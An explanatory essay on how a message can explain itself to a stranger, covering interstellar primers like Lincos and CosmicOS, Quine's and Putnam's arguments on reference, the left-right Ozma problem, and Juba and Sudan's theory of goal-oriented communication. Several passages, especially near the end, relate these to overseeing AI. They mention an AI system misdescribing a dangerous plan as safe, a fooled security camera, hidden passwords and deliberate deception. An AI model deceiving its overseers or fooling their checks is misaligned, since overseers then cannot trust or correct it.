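Bassi's own complaint is that Lincos wavers between a formal system and an act of communication. Freudenthal presented it as a step towards the *characteristica universalis*, the perfect symbolic language with which the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped to settle disputes by calculation. But Freudenthal took only the punctuation and the treatment of variables from formal logic, and drew the rest from ordinary languages. Lincos has no general rules of syntax, and its questions with "why" and "whether"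 look exactly like statements. Freudenthal did this deliberately, because he thought that full formalisation suits a language only when nobody has to communicate in it. Bassi accepts this but wonders how solving one particular problem of communication could then bring a universal language closer.

Part of the explanation may be that Freudenthal wanted more from the project than contact with extraterrestrials. Lentink (2025), in *The Cosmic Language*, argues that he also used it to pursue aims in mathematics teaching and formal linguistics. The compromise makes Lincos harder for the receiver to interpret. In the first chapter a wrong guess will sooner or later contradict a true equation, whereas in the third the receiver can often only guess what a character meant. Freudenthal nevertheless wrote in 1974 that decoding Lincos would be easy. People can test this kind of claim, and Michael Busch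 and Rachel Reddick later did so with a message of their own.

### Chemistry, a printed primer and a stricter logic

Several later designers kept Freudenthal's opening and changed what follows it. In 1990 the mathematician Carl DeVito and the linguist Richard Oehrle proposed a language that goes from counting to the chemical elements. It then defines units of measurement using the melting and boiling of pure substances and the behavior of gases. The receiver needs a laboratory but no experience of conversation, so this language fits the first view better than Lincos does. However, it has no obvious way to introduce words such as "know".

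The Canadian scientists Yvan Dutil and Stéphane Dumas wrote the primer for Cosmic Call, a message that radio astronomers beamed at nearby stars in 1999. It consists of 23 pages, each of them a grid of black and white dots, so the receiver has to arrange the signal into rows before reading anything. The first page writes each number in three ways, as The Universe of Discourse's *A message to the aliens, part 1/23 (numbers)* (2015) explains:

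```
•••• •••  =  0111  =  7
```

The 7 here stands for a symbol that Dutil and Dumas invented. The dots give the number directly, the middle group is the same number in binary, and the receiver can check each version against the others. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Annotated Cosmic Call Primer*, the arithmetic that follows includes 1/0, which introduces a sign for "undetermined", and 1/3, which serves the same purpose as Freudenthal's repeating fractions. A page on exponents prepares the receiver for very large numbers. The next page introduces unknowns with the line "What is X? X + 2 = 3. X = 1."

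Alexander Ollongren, a Dutch astronomer and computer scientist, kept the name Lincos but rebuilt the language on constructive logic, in which a claim that something exists must come with an example or a method for finding one. He proposed sending a text in a human language with a logical commentary on it, including proofs that the receiver can check step by step. This removes much of the looseness that Bassi complained about. However, a valid proof shows only that the commentary's conclusions follow from its premises, and the receiver could follow every step without knowing what the nouns in the text refer to.

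### Definitions that the receiver can run

Paul Fitzpatrick, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed CosmicOS as a programming language. Once the receiver has learned a few basic operations, most new words come with a short program that carries out what the word means. CosmicOS (2014) gives an example of how the notation works:

```
(= 20 (+ 5 15))     as Fitzpatrick writes it
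(2 20 (10 5 15))    as the message encodes it
```

The first number inside each pair of brackets is the memory slot of the operation to use. Slot 2 holds the test for equality and slot 10 holds addition, so the line means that 20 equals the sum of 5 and 15. The numbers 2 and 10 are arbitrary labels, and the receiver has to learn from examples which operations they stand for.

*Coding for contact* presents a version of CosmicOS that is 303,242 symbols long and uses only four distinct symbols, two for binary digits and two for brackets. The block 2233 recurs in the opening lines and seems to mark the end of a statement, which would give the receiver a place to start decoding. The message covers arithmetic and logic, then conditionals ("if this, do that"), lists, sets and a simple model of a computer, and then the chemical elements and simulated electronic circuits. Fitzpatrick also adopted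 Freudenthal's idea of staging scenes between characters, but in CosmicOS the characters can live in a simulated world that the receiver can run.

On the CosmicOS website, Fitzpatrick gives two reasons for using code. The receiver can understand a program by studying how it works, or by treating it as a black box and seeing what it does. The receiver can also run experiments that the message never mentions. Fitzpatrick admits that this assumes a receiver with a computer, or with enough patience to do the work of one. He also says he is motivated by the possibility that the reader is an artificial intelligence, and that he wants the message to be a challenge for AI.

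By running programs, a receiver can find mistakes that examples alone would leave hidden. Suppose the receiver has taken = to mean "is no greater than". A program that multiplies the whole numbers from *n* down to 1 by counting down until *n* = 0 would still give correct results, because 0 is the only natural number no greater than 0. But a program that looks for 5 in the list 8, 3, 5 would stop at the 3. If the message gives the correct answer as third place, the receiver learns that something is wrong and can try other readings of = until the program gives that answer. Freudenthal's receiver can only wait for another example. The computer scientists Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan later built a theory of communication around checks of this kind.

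A program can also describe something too complicated for a list of facts. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, estimates that a simulation of the 1,000 most significant objects in the solar system would fit in less than 100 kilobytes. Someone running it could immediately find where the planets will be on any date, even if the sender is light years away.

McConnell also warns that the receiver may be able to run a program without understanding its inner workings or purpose, and he compares this to present-day AI. People who oversee AI systems are already in this position. CosmicOS is helpful because Fitzpatrick arranged its programs to build up from simple ones, but nobody arranged the inside of a neural network for a reader.

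### A computer on one page

Nguyen and Kay (2015), in *The Cuneiform Tablets of 2015*, applied the idea to human readers, so that people could run today's software centuries or even millennia from now, when no machine that can run it has survived. Their message consists of a one-page description of a simple imaginary computer, called Chifir, and a program for Chifir that imitates the old machine and runs its software. The reader writes a program that behaves like Chifir, a task Nguyen and Kay hoped would take "a fun afternoon", and then loads the rest of the message into it.

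Chifir has just 15 instructions. Each consists of four numbers, the first for the operation and the other three for locations in memory. For example, instruction 7 adds the contents of two locations and stores the sum in a third. The disk carries a short explanation in plain English of how to read its bits. The first bits form a picture of the page that describes Chifir, and the rest are the program. The message is therefore self-explanatory only to someone who can read English and knows how to program, which is a much easier starting point than Freudenthal's.

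Sitaker (2018), in *Bootstrapping instruction set*, implemented Chifir's processor in 32 minutes and its screen in another 28. Running the original software is harder. Nguyen and Kay's example was Smalltalk-72, an early programming system, and participants in the forum discussion *Virtual Machines and One Page Computing* could find nobody who had it working on Chifir. One noted that Chifir has no mouse, and that Smalltalk-72 is hardly usable without one.

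A hobbyist later made Cuneiforth, a disk image that follows the same plan but contains a different programming system. *Implementing Cuneiforth VM with Sixel graphics in Zig 0.16.0* (2026) describes how a programmer got it running from the one-page picture. The page doesn't say what should happen when a result is too big for its place in memory, so two readers could build computers that both fit the description but give different answers. Nguyen and Kay had suggested including startup tests, which could catch such differences.

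The page also contains a mistake. According to it, the computer moves on to the next instruction after every instruction except numbers 1 and 2, which are jumps to another part of the program. But number 2 jumps only if a certain value is zero. If the value is anything else, a computer that followed the page literally would repeat the same instruction forever. The programmer saw that nobody would want this and had the computer move on instead.

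## The second view: a description alone cannot fix what its words refer to

The programmer repaired the mistake in Chifir's one-page description by guessing what its makers wanted. Several twentieth-century philosophers argued that readers need more than the description itself even when it contains no mistakes, because more than one way of matching its words to things will make it true. They were writing about human language and knowledge, but the problem is worst for a message that has to explain itself.

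### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "Gavagai". The linguist asks "Gavagai?" in various situations, finds that people assent whenever a rabbit is there, and writes down "rabbit" as the translation.

Other translations fit the same answers. "Gavagai" might apply to brief stages of a rabbit's life, or to parts of a rabbit that are still attached to it. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit stages and rabbit parts, so people would assent on the same occasions whichever meaning the word had. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of it.

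The linguist might point to an ear and then a foot and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A yes seems to rule out "rabbit part" as the meaning of "gavagai", since an ear and a foot are different parts. But to ask the question, the linguist must already have translated "is the same as". *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the words used for it might instead mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case a speaker who means rabbit parts would also say yes. A translator can keep almost any reading of one word by adjusting the readings of others.

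Quine accepted that the linguist can translate "Gavagai" as a whole sentence, roughly "there's a rabbit here", because it reports something that everyone present can observe. In this case only the single word is in doubt. He also thought that behaviour could identify the words of basic logic, since a word for "not" turns any short sentence that people assent to into one they dissent from. But he doubted that even whole sentences have a single correct translation when nobody can check them just by looking, as with "neutrinos have mass". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that two translations of a whole theory can fit everything the speakers say and do, even though the same sentence is true in one and false in the other. These doubts remain even with a live speaker and a rabbit in plain view, because pointing narrows the possible meanings but still leaves more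 than one. Quine's linguist has about as much to work with as the overseer of an AI system, and far more than the receiver of a radio message.

People overcome this problem in practice. McKenzie (2022), in *Investigating the foundations of meaning in a xenolanguage*, applies Quine's problem to extraterrestrials, who might take "dog" to mean the animal's colour, its happiness or an offer to give it away. He then points to pidgins, the makeshift languages that develop between groups that don't share one, and to the explorer Jacques Cartier, whose expedition collected enough words along the St. Lawrence River for linguists to identify the language family today. But Cartier and the villagers shared gestures and human bodies, and McKenzie is not optimistic about cases with "massive differences in ontological perception", which an unfamiliar AI system might have.

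### What a pattern conveys by itself

The mathematician Max Newman had already worked out what a description can convey without a speaker or a rabbit to observe. His *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) replied to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who held that people can know only the structure of the unperceived world. Two collections have the same structure if one can pair off their members so that related things in one always correspond to related things in the other. In Newman's example, a group of people has the same structure as a map with a dot for each person and a line between every two who are acquainted.

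Suppose that in a group of four people, A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and no other pair is acquainted. Acquaintance then arranges them in a ring. If a sender leaves out the word "acquaintance" and states only that some relation arranges four things in a ring, the statement is true of any four things, because in mathematics any list of pairs is a relation, and any four things can be listed in pairs that make a ring. The receiver learns only that there are four things. Newman concluded that structure is informative only when it belongs to a definite relation, and the receiver has to know which relation that is.

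Hilary Putnam later turned this kind of reasoning into an argument about words, in an appendix to *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Iseda (1997), in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, illustrates it with three words and five things, but three things are enough. Imagine a vault that contains only a diamond, a pedestal and a camera, and shift every word along by one:

| Word | Ordinary reading | Shifted reading |
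|---|---|---|
| "diamond" | the diamond | the pedestal |
| "pedestal" | the pedestal | the camera |
| "camera" | the camera | the diamond |
| "glitters" | true of the diamond only | true of the pedestal only |
| "rests on" | relates the diamond to the pedestal | relates the pedestal to the camera |
| "faces" | relates the camera to the pedestal | relates the diamond to the camera |

"The diamond rests on the pedestal" is true on the ordinary reading. On the shifted reading it is about the pedestal and the camera, which the shifted "rests on" relates in that order, so it is still true. "The camera glitters" is false on the ordinary reading. On the shifted reading it is about the diamond, while "glitters" now applies only to the pedestal, so it is still false. The same thing happens with every sentence. If *f* is the shift, *R* any relation, and *R′* the relation that holds between *f*(*x*)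 and *f*(*y*) whenever *R* holds between *x* and *y*, then:

```
R(a, b) is true   exactly when   R′(f(a), f(b)) is true
```

Sentences with "every" and "some" also keep their truth values, because the shift uses each object exactly once. There are six such readings for three objects, including the ordinary one, and about 2.4 billion billion for twenty.

The objection that the pedestal does not rest on the camera assumes the ordinary sense of "rests on", but Putnam was asking what gives the phrase that sense. If the sender adds a sentence explaining that "rests on" means physical support, the receiver can reinterpret the words of that sentence too.

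Putnam also showed that descriptions of what would happen in other circumstances don't help. In the sentence "A cat is on a mat", "cat" could mean cherries and "mat" could mean trees in any possible situation where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words would have their usual meanings. In all other situations, both would mean quarks. The reinterpreted sentence is true in exactly the situations where the original is true, and "on" keeps its ordinary meaning.

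### A swap that needs no other changes

Readings like these seem contrived because they give gerrymandered meanings to ordinary words. In complex arithmetic, a swap works without any gerrymandering. Mathematicians introduce *i* as a number whose square is −1, but −*i* has the same square. Here is a correct calculation, followed by the same calculation with the two exchanged:

```
(2 + 3i)(1 − i) = 5 + i
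(2 − 3i)(1 + i) = 5 − i
```

The second is correct too, with "plus", "times" and "equals" keeping their meanings. This holds for every statement that uses only real numbers, *i* and arithmetic operations. A sender who taught complex numbers through such statements could therefore never tell the receiver which of the two square roots of −1 *i* stands for.

Counting numbers are harder to misinterpret. Apart from 0, only 1 equals its own square, and adding 1s produces all the rest, so a reader cannot swap two of them without also changing what "plus" or "times" means. This is one good reason for a primer to start with counting.

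Mathematicians never need to know which square root of −1 is *i*, and arguably there is nothing to know. The choice matters when somebody draws the numbers on a page, where by convention multiplying by *i* means a quarter turn anticlockwise. A receiver who had chosen the other root would draw everything in mirror image. The internal representations of two neural networks can also differ by a reflection.

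### Left, right and the Ozma problem

In *The Ambidextrous Universe* (1964), the mathematics columnist Martin Gardner asked how people could explain "left" by radio to someone on a distant planet. He called this the Ozma problem, after Project Ozma, Frank Drake's 1960 search for alien signals. The sender may say anything and ask the receiver to do any experiment, but they must not both observe the same asymmetric object. If they could both see a particular spiral galaxy, for example, the sender could use its shape to explain "left".

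Under this rule, definitions become circular. Left is the side on which the Sun sets for someone facing north. North is the direction of the pole from above which an observer sees the Earth turn anticlockwise. A wheel turns anticlockwise if its top moves to the left.

Until the 1950s, physicists believed that the laws of nature work equally well in a mirror, in which case no experiment could have helped to tell left from right. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had tested this for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. In a test reported in 1957, Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues cooled radioactive cobalt-60 to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and lined up the spins of its nuclei with a magnetic field. They found that the decaying nuclei emitted more electrons against the direction of their spin than along it. In a mirror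 beside the apparatus, the nuclei would spin the other way but most of the electrons would still leave from the same end. The mirror image would therefore show more electrons leaving along the spin than against it, which cobalt-60 never does.

The sender can now tell the receiver to put cold cobalt-60 inside a coil of wire, send electrons round the wire, and look at the coil from the end where more electrons come out of the cobalt. At the top of the coil, the electrons in the wire are moving to the left.

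These instructions fail if the receiver is made of antimatter, a case Richard Feynman used to warn his students about. Antimatter atoms have positively charged positrons where ordinary atoms have electrons. The receiver would use anti-cobalt and send positrons round the wire, so it would see the mirror image of Wu's result and take "left" to mean our right. Nothing earlier in the message would have exposed the problem, because antihydrogen emits the same 21-centimetre wave as hydrogen, as far as anyone has measured, and the receiver would have agreed about every unit.

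In 1964 James Cronin, Val Fitch and their colleagues discovered that matter and mirror-reversed antimatter behave slightly differently. Physicists call this CP violation, after charge and parity, the two properties reversed. The sender can use it to find out whether the receiver is made of matter or antimatter. The neutral kaon is an unstable particle about 974 times as heavy as an electron, and its longer-lived form produces a positron in some decays and an electron in others. Later experiments found that about 50.17% of these decays produce the positron. The sender can ask whether the more common particle is also the kind in the receiver's own atoms. If it is, the receiver is made of antimatter and should swap left and right. Establishing such a small difference with confidence takes about a million decays, but the receiver can answer the question without already knowing left from right.

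### What physical constants contribute

The sender conveyed "left" by getting the receiver to look at a piece of cobalt, though not the same piece the sender was looking at. No number of extra sentences could have conveyed it without such an observation. This is remote ostension, in which the sender picks out a thing by telling the receiver how to observe another instance of it. In Newman's terms, this method supplies the definite relation that a pattern lacks.

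The hydrogen unit on the Voyager cover works in the same way. In 1960, Drake had already tuned his telescope to hydrogen's frequency, 1,420 megahertz, hoping that astronomers elsewhere would also think of it as a meeting place (Vakoch 2014, *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication*).

A number such as 1,420 megahertz means nothing to a receiver who doesn't know how long a second is. Dimensionless constants avoid this problem. A proton is 1836.15 times as heavy as an electron in any system of units, so a receiver who has measured the ratio might recognise the number before learning any of the words around it. The sender has to give enough digits, because the purely mathematical quantity 6π⁵ is about 1836.12. "1836" alone could be either, but two decimal places are enough to distinguish them.

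Remote ostension is still a kind of pointing, so Quine's difficulty applies to it too. The finder of a Voyager probe, for instance, has to work out which of hydrogen's quantities the digit 1 stands for. A mass ratio identifies protons and electrons but doesn't determine whether the receiver thinks of them as small objects or as ripples in a field. The receiver also has to notice that the message has moved from mathematics to physics, which readers have found difficult in decoding tests. Finally, the method requires a receiver who can measure something, or who has learned from those who did.

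### The Maya texts

In a chapter of Vakoch's book, the anthropologist Ben Finney and the historian Jerry Bentley describe a case in which scholars began with numbers and astronomy and then got stuck. In the nineteenth century the Abbé Brasseur de Bourbourg found a manuscript in which a Spanish bishop had recorded the Maya signs for days and months. Scholars soon understood the numerals, in which a dot is one and a bar is five, and eventually the base-20 arithmetic and the calendar cycles of the Sun, Moon and Venus. Most of the writing remained unreadable until after 1952.

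Finney and Bentley argue that the early success probably delayed the rest of the decipherment, because it encouraged scholars to believe that every sign stood for an idea and had nothing to do with speech, as Europeans had once believed about Egyptian hieroglyphs. A carved altar at Copan, once interpreted as a record of a congress of astronomers, turned out to show sixteen of the city's rulers. In 1952 the Russian scholar Yuri Knorozov showed that the signs stand for syllables and parts of words, which scholars could work out with the help of living Mayan languages. Most of the texts are about kings, dynasties and wars.

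When Finney presented this at a space congress in Jerusalem in 1994, members of the audience lectured him on prime numbers and physical constants. They had some reason to object, because Maya scribes wrote for other Maya and provided no primer, so the case can't show that a primer would fail. It does show that readers can fully understand the mathematics in a text without getting any closer to understanding the rest. Scholars first understood the numbers and the cycles in the sky, which they could observe for themselves. To understand the rest, they needed a related language that people still speak, and an interstellar sender can't count on the receiver having one. The Mayanist Michael Coe holds that nobody has ever translated a script without knowing its language. His example is Etruscan, which survives in more than 10,000 funerary inscriptions that scholars can pronounce but, he says, have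 never translated.

In the same book, the literary scholar Richard Saint-Gelais calls a self-interpreting message a paradox, because the message has to contain the context that readers normally bring to it. He draws two triangles pointing away from each other on the blackboard, and his students don't know what they mean until he tells them to imagine being in an elevator. The problem can be worse for intentions than for objects. Drake wondered whether a finder of the Pioneer plaque would take the man's raised arm for a greeting or a threat, according to Vakoch's *Universal Translator Might be Needed to Understand ET*.

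### Are some meanings more natural than others?

David Lewis thought Putnam's conclusion was plainly false and set out to find the mistake. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), he argues that the world itself limits what words can refer to. Most possible collections of things are arbitrary, like his example of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A few have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences in nature, and these are better candidates for what a word means. For Lewis, the correct interpretation of a language is the one that best balances natural referents with true sentences.

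Putnam answered that any such proposal is "just more theory", another set of words open to reinterpretation. Lewis replied that the constraint fixes what words refer to by being met, whether or not anyone can state it in words a sceptic will accept. Lewis's reply seems right, and it would explain how words could have definite referents, but it gives a receiver no procedure for finding them.

Lewis's account suits the designers of interstellar messages rather well, because their messages begin with the properties he considered most natural, those that physics discovers, such as mass and charge. Cats and puddles are less natural because defining them in terms of physics takes many steps. But in a footnote he concedes that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts are hardly worse candidates than rabbits, so naturalness does little to resolve Quine's original example. It also doesn't distinguish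 *i* from −*i*, which are exactly alike, or guarantee that an AI system divides the world into the same categories as a physicist would.

### Assuming that the speaker makes sense

Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, relied on the principle of charity. An interpreter who hears "Es regnet" whenever it rains knows neither what the speaker means nor what the speaker believes. Davidson's interpreter therefore assumes that the speaker is rational and has beliefs broadly like the interpreter's own. If it is raining, the speaker probably believes that it is, and the sentence probably means "it is raining".

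Davidson acknowledged that charity does not rule out every odd reading. If "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, then "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true. He compared the choice of reading to the choice between Fahrenheit and centigrade, where either scale works if used consistently.

His other example, in which someone calls emeralds blue, is more troubling for an overseer. The interpreter can decide that this person means green by "blue", or that the person means blue and is wrong about emeralds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that nothing in the world settles which is correct. An overseer whose AI system describes a dangerous plan as safe would want to know whether the system uses "safe" differently or has misjudged the plan, because a difference in usage calls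 for a clearer word, while a misjudgment is a reason to trust the system less. Charity also assumes that the speaker is much like the interpreter. That was reasonable for Cartier, and Freudenthal asked his receivers to assume the same about the sender. But whether an AI system is much like its overseer is part of what the overseer is trying to find out.

### Does the remaining ambiguity matter?

One might reply that an ambiguity is harmless if it never changes what anyone does. This reply works well against Putnam's argument. If an AI system understood every word about the vault in the shifted way, "guard the diamond" would be about the pedestal, but "guard" would have shifted too, and the system would do exactly what its owner wanted. The ambiguity of "gavagai" is mostly harmless for the same reason, since a cook who orders an undetached rabbit part gets the same delivery as one who orders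 a rabbit. But a receiver who has left and right reversed will turn the wrong valve the first time an instruction depends on them.

It is hard to know that an ambiguity will never change an action. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which on one version applies to green things up to a certain date and to blue things afterwards. Until that date, someone who means grue by "green" behaves exactly like everyone else. The two reporters in the vault story of Christiano and colleagues are a less artificial case, since their answers differ only in situations that the training left out. After a thousand matching answers, an overseer can rule out every reading that would have changed one of those answers, but not a reading that would first change the next one.

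## The third view: understanding comes from exchange about goals that can be checked

Two parties who can never be sure they mean the same thing may still achieve a goal together, and they can often tell whether they have. *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (Juba and Sudan, 2007) formalizes this idea with two characters, Alice and Bob, who speak different languages and can only send each other strings of 0s and 1s.

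Suppose a third party who knows both Alice's and Bob's languages gives them translation rules that are correct except that they swap "left" with "right" and "clockwise" with "anticlockwise". Unless Alice and Bob can detect the swap, for example with Wu's cobalt experiment, their conversation will make perfect sense to both of them. Juba and Sudan conclude that anyone who hopes to do without the third party must count this conversation as a success, because neither speaker could distinguish it from a correctly translated one.

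They limit this idea because Bob can't tell one silent Alice from another either, and silence isn't a success. So they ask what Bob wants from the conversation and judge it by whether he gets that. In *Compatibility among Diversity*, a later survey of the theory, Juba accepts Quine's argument that nobody can work out a partner's codebook in full generality. The theory is instead about achieving particular effects, which Juba thinks is possible in most natural cases.

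### Finding the factors of 91

Suppose Bob wants the factors of 91. Alice can find them, but she writes binary numbers backwards, and Bob doesn't know this. He works through a list of interpreters, which are programs that translate his messages into a language Alice might speak and translate her replies back. Here are three of them:

| Interpreter | Bob sends | Alice reads | Alice replies | Bob reads | Product |
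|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 1011011 | 109 | nothing | nothing | none |
| Reverses Bob's messages only | 1101101 | 91 | 111 and 1011 | 7 and 11 | 77 |
| Reverses messages both ways | 1101101 | 91 | 111 and 1011 | 7 and 13 | 91 |

With the first interpreter, Alice reads a prime number, so she has no factors to send. With the next, she answers correctly, but Bob misreads her 13 as 11. Only the last gives two numbers that multiply to 91, so Bob can stop there. He needed no primer and didn't have to guess what Alice intended.

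Bob could have factored 91 himself. If the number had several hundred digits, he could still check two candidate factors quickly by multiplying them, but he might be unable to find the right ones. Sudan (2009), in the lecture slides *Universal Semantic Communication*, lists breaking cryptosystems among the problems the method covers, and some cryptosystems are secure only because factoring is hard.

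Bob has to choose his check carefully. If he accepted any two whole numbers that multiply to 91, Alice could satisfy him by replying with 1 and 91, so he should also require both numbers to be greater than 1.

Another problem is that an interpreter could ignore Alice and find the factors by trying small divisors. It would pass the check, and Bob would wrongly think he was communicating with Alice. Juba and Sudan acknowledge this, and say that Bob can be sure he gained something from Alice only if the problem is too hard for him to solve alone. In *Universal Semantic Communication II*, Juba and Sudan (2008) discuss a teacher who wants to know whether a student can solve problems that the teacher can already solve. They propose measuring how much computation goes into interpreting the student's answers. If it is too little to solve the problem, the student must be able to solve it.

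Even when the exchange succeeds, Bob may not have learned Alice's language. He has an interpreter that works for factoring and might fail on any other subject. In his slides, Sudan says that Bob learns the language functionally but not formally.

### What Bob can and cannot decide

The theorems concern yes-or-no problems and assume that Alice is helpful. Juba and Sudan call her helpful if some Bob, not necessarily the one she is talking to, could solve the problem with her help in a reasonable time, no matter what messages came before. A reasonable time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

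The condition about earlier messages excludes an Alice who secretly tosses a coin before each answer and swaps yes and no if it lands heads. Someone who knew the tosses could use her answers, but Bob couldn't. It also excludes an Alice who stops answering for good after one garbled message, which matters because Bob will send her many garbled messages.

With a sufficiently powerful and helpful Alice, Bob can solve every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a board game that lasts 40 moves, with ten choices at each move. There are 10⁴⁰ ways to play, but the computer can try them one after another, keeping track of only 40 moves at a time.

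Checking a claim about who wins is harder than multiplying two numbers, so Bob uses an interactive proof, in which he asks random questions that only someone with a true claim can keep answering correctly. For example, a colour-blind person's friend claims that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, either swaps them or not, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the friend would have to guess, and would get 20 answers in a row right about once in a million attempts. A run of 20 correct answers therefore convinces the colour-blind person, who still can't see the difference.

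Every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, and working out the right answers to Bob's questions is itself a problem in PSPACE. A powerful enough Alice can therefore supply them. Bob proceeds like this:

1. He picks an interpreter and assumes that the answer to his problem is yes, or that it is no.
2. He runs the interactive proof, using the interpreter to get each answer from Alice.
3. If the proof succeeds, he accepts the assumed answer. If it fails, either the interpreter or the assumption is wrong, and he tries another combination.

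A bad interpreter wastes Bob's time, but it will almost never lead him to accept something false. He can't know in advance how long each interpreter needs, and some would run forever, so he works in phases. In each phase he adds one interpreter to the list and doubles the time limit for all the earlier ones.

For problems outside PSPACE, no Bob succeeds with every helpful Alice. Sudan sketches the reason in his slides. Suppose Alice answers in whatever way will end the conversation soonest unless Bob uses her language. She is still helpful to anyone who uses it. But a computer with a reasonable amount of memory could simulate any conversation in which Bob doesn't use it, including Alice's part, so Bob can't learn anything from that conversation that the computer couldn't work out alone.

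If Bob understood and trusted Alice, he could learn the answer to any problem, because this Alice has unlimited powers. Researchers already knew that a Bob who understands Alice but doesn't trust her can solve every problem in PSPACE but no others. Juba and Sudan found that the same limit applies to a Bob who trusts her but doesn't understand her.

Juba and Sudan also describe a version that needs no conversation, which would suit a sender light years away. Alice sends a program, then a result of running it, then the input that gave the result. For example, she could send a program for multiplying, a very large number and then its two prime factors. A receiver who couldn't have found the factors can still confirm them, and learns that the signal isn't noise and that its sender can solve a hard puzzle. The receiver would still have to work out how to run the program, which is the problem CosmicOS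 is meant to solve.

### The price of trying everything

The search takes a very long time. An interpreter is a program, and a program is a string of bits, so adding one bit to its length doubles the number of candidates. If Bob could test a billion interpreters a second, which is generous since Alice has to answer each time, he would need:

| Length of the interpreter | Candidates | Time to try them all |
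|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about a million | a thousandth of a second |
| 40 bits | about a trillion | 18 minutes |
| 60 bits | about a billion billion | 37 years |
| 100 bits | about 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A hundred bits is about as much information as a dozen typed characters, and an interpreter for a whole language would surely be longer.

No cleverer search would help in general. Juba and Sudan prove this by imagining a family of Alices, each of whom answers only messages that begin with her own password. Each Alice counts as helpful, because someone who knew her password could use her answers. Bob learns from silence only that his password was wrong, so he may have to try nearly every password. The proof assumes that Bob can't quickly solve every problem in PSPACE by himself. If he could, he wouldn't need Alice.

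The proof also treats Alice as a black box. An overseer can look inside an AI system and might find a password there without guessing. This wouldn't always work, because a program can check a password without storing it, as many websites do.

### Telling whether it is working

Sudan pointed out a weakness of the original theory in his slides: "Who wants to talk to a PSPACE-complete server?" (A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in PSPACE.) *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) therefore extends the theory to goals of any kind. Its standard example is a computer trying to print a document on a printer whose format it doesn't know. The computer is the user, the printer is the server, and an imaginary referee decides whether the right page came out.

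They credit early twentieth-century philosophers with the idea that the meaning of a message is what it achieves. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a builder who calls out "slab!" and an assistant who brings one. If slabs arrive whenever the builder wants them, it's not clear what else there is to ask about the meaning of "slab". Quine would have asked whether the assistant was bringing slabs or undetached slab parts, but the answer makes no difference to the building work.

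The referee may know things that the user doesn't, so the user needs some way of telling how things are going. Goldreich and colleagues call this sensing, and it should have two properties:

- It is safe if it doesn't go on reporting success when the user is failing.
- It is viable if there is something the user could do, with the server at hand, that would make it report success.

A sensor that always reports success is viable but not safe. The same is true of the security camera in the vault story, because a robber can make it show the diamond after it is gone. A sensor that always reports failure is safe but not viable.

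With sensing that has both properties, a single strategy works with every helpful server. The user tries one way of communicating after another and drops each as soon as sensing shows that it isn't working. With a printer, this means trying every format and looking at the paper. The strategy proves that the goal is achievable, though Goldreich and colleagues don't recommend using it in practice. They advise trying the most likely formats first, since the user then loses little if the guess is right and still succeeds eventually if it is wrong.

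The strategy can fail any finite number of times before it succeeds, and the theory assumes that the user can always recover. That assumption is reasonable for a printer, where a failed attempt wastes some paper, but it is dangerous for a reactor, where a user who tries commands to find the one that shuts it down may not be able to recover from a wrong one.

Sensing is necessary when the user has a single task and must succeed with every server in some class. The user has to stop at some point, and a strategy that reliably stops only after succeeding contains a test for success.

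For an endless series of tasks, sensing isn't always necessary. Suppose the user must get a certain message delivered each day. The user can try one strategy on the first day, two on the second and three on the third. Eventually every day's attempts include one that works, although the user never finds out which. A stranded hiker who calls for help in every language they know is doing something similar. This approach works only if it does no harm for the server to deliver other messages too.

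Another of their results matters more for AI. If a user's sensing is reliable enough to limit the number of failures with every helpful server, it must be reliable with every server, including hostile ones. This is because a helpful server can do anything when it receives a message that isn't in its language. So for any hostile server, there is a helpful one that behaves identically until someone addresses it in its language. An overseer who must allow for every kind of misunderstanding therefore needs checks strong enough to catch deliberate deception. Juba notes that this leads engineers to cryptography even when they only want two devices to be compatible.

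However, an overseer can often restart the system from the same state before every question, which Bob can't do. Goldreich and colleagues show that resetting the server helps because a bad message then can't affect later exchanges. Resetting also prevents the server from adapting its answers to earlier questions, which lets the user check answers to some problems that are probably beyond PSPACE. Many AI models can be run this way, but resetting a system that acts in the world doesn't undo what it has already done there.

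### Starting from better guesses

Printers that use the PostScript language expect a file to begin with the characters %!PS-Adobe. To someone who has never heard of PostScript, this is like an 80-bit password, and trying every possibility at a billion a second would take about 38 million years, but any printer engineer would try the right characters almost immediately. Juba and Sudan (2010) set out to describe this difference mathematically in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*.

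They suppose that the server was built with certain users in mind, and write *Q* for the probability it gives to each way of communicating. The user has a similar set of expectations, *P*. The agreement between them is the total overlap:

```
agreement = sum, over all ways of communicating, of the smaller of P and Q
```

Suppose a printer's designer expects 60% of users to send PostScript and 40% to send plain text. The user gives PostScript a probability of 20%, plain text 10%, and formats the printer doesn't accept the remaining 70%. The agreement is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

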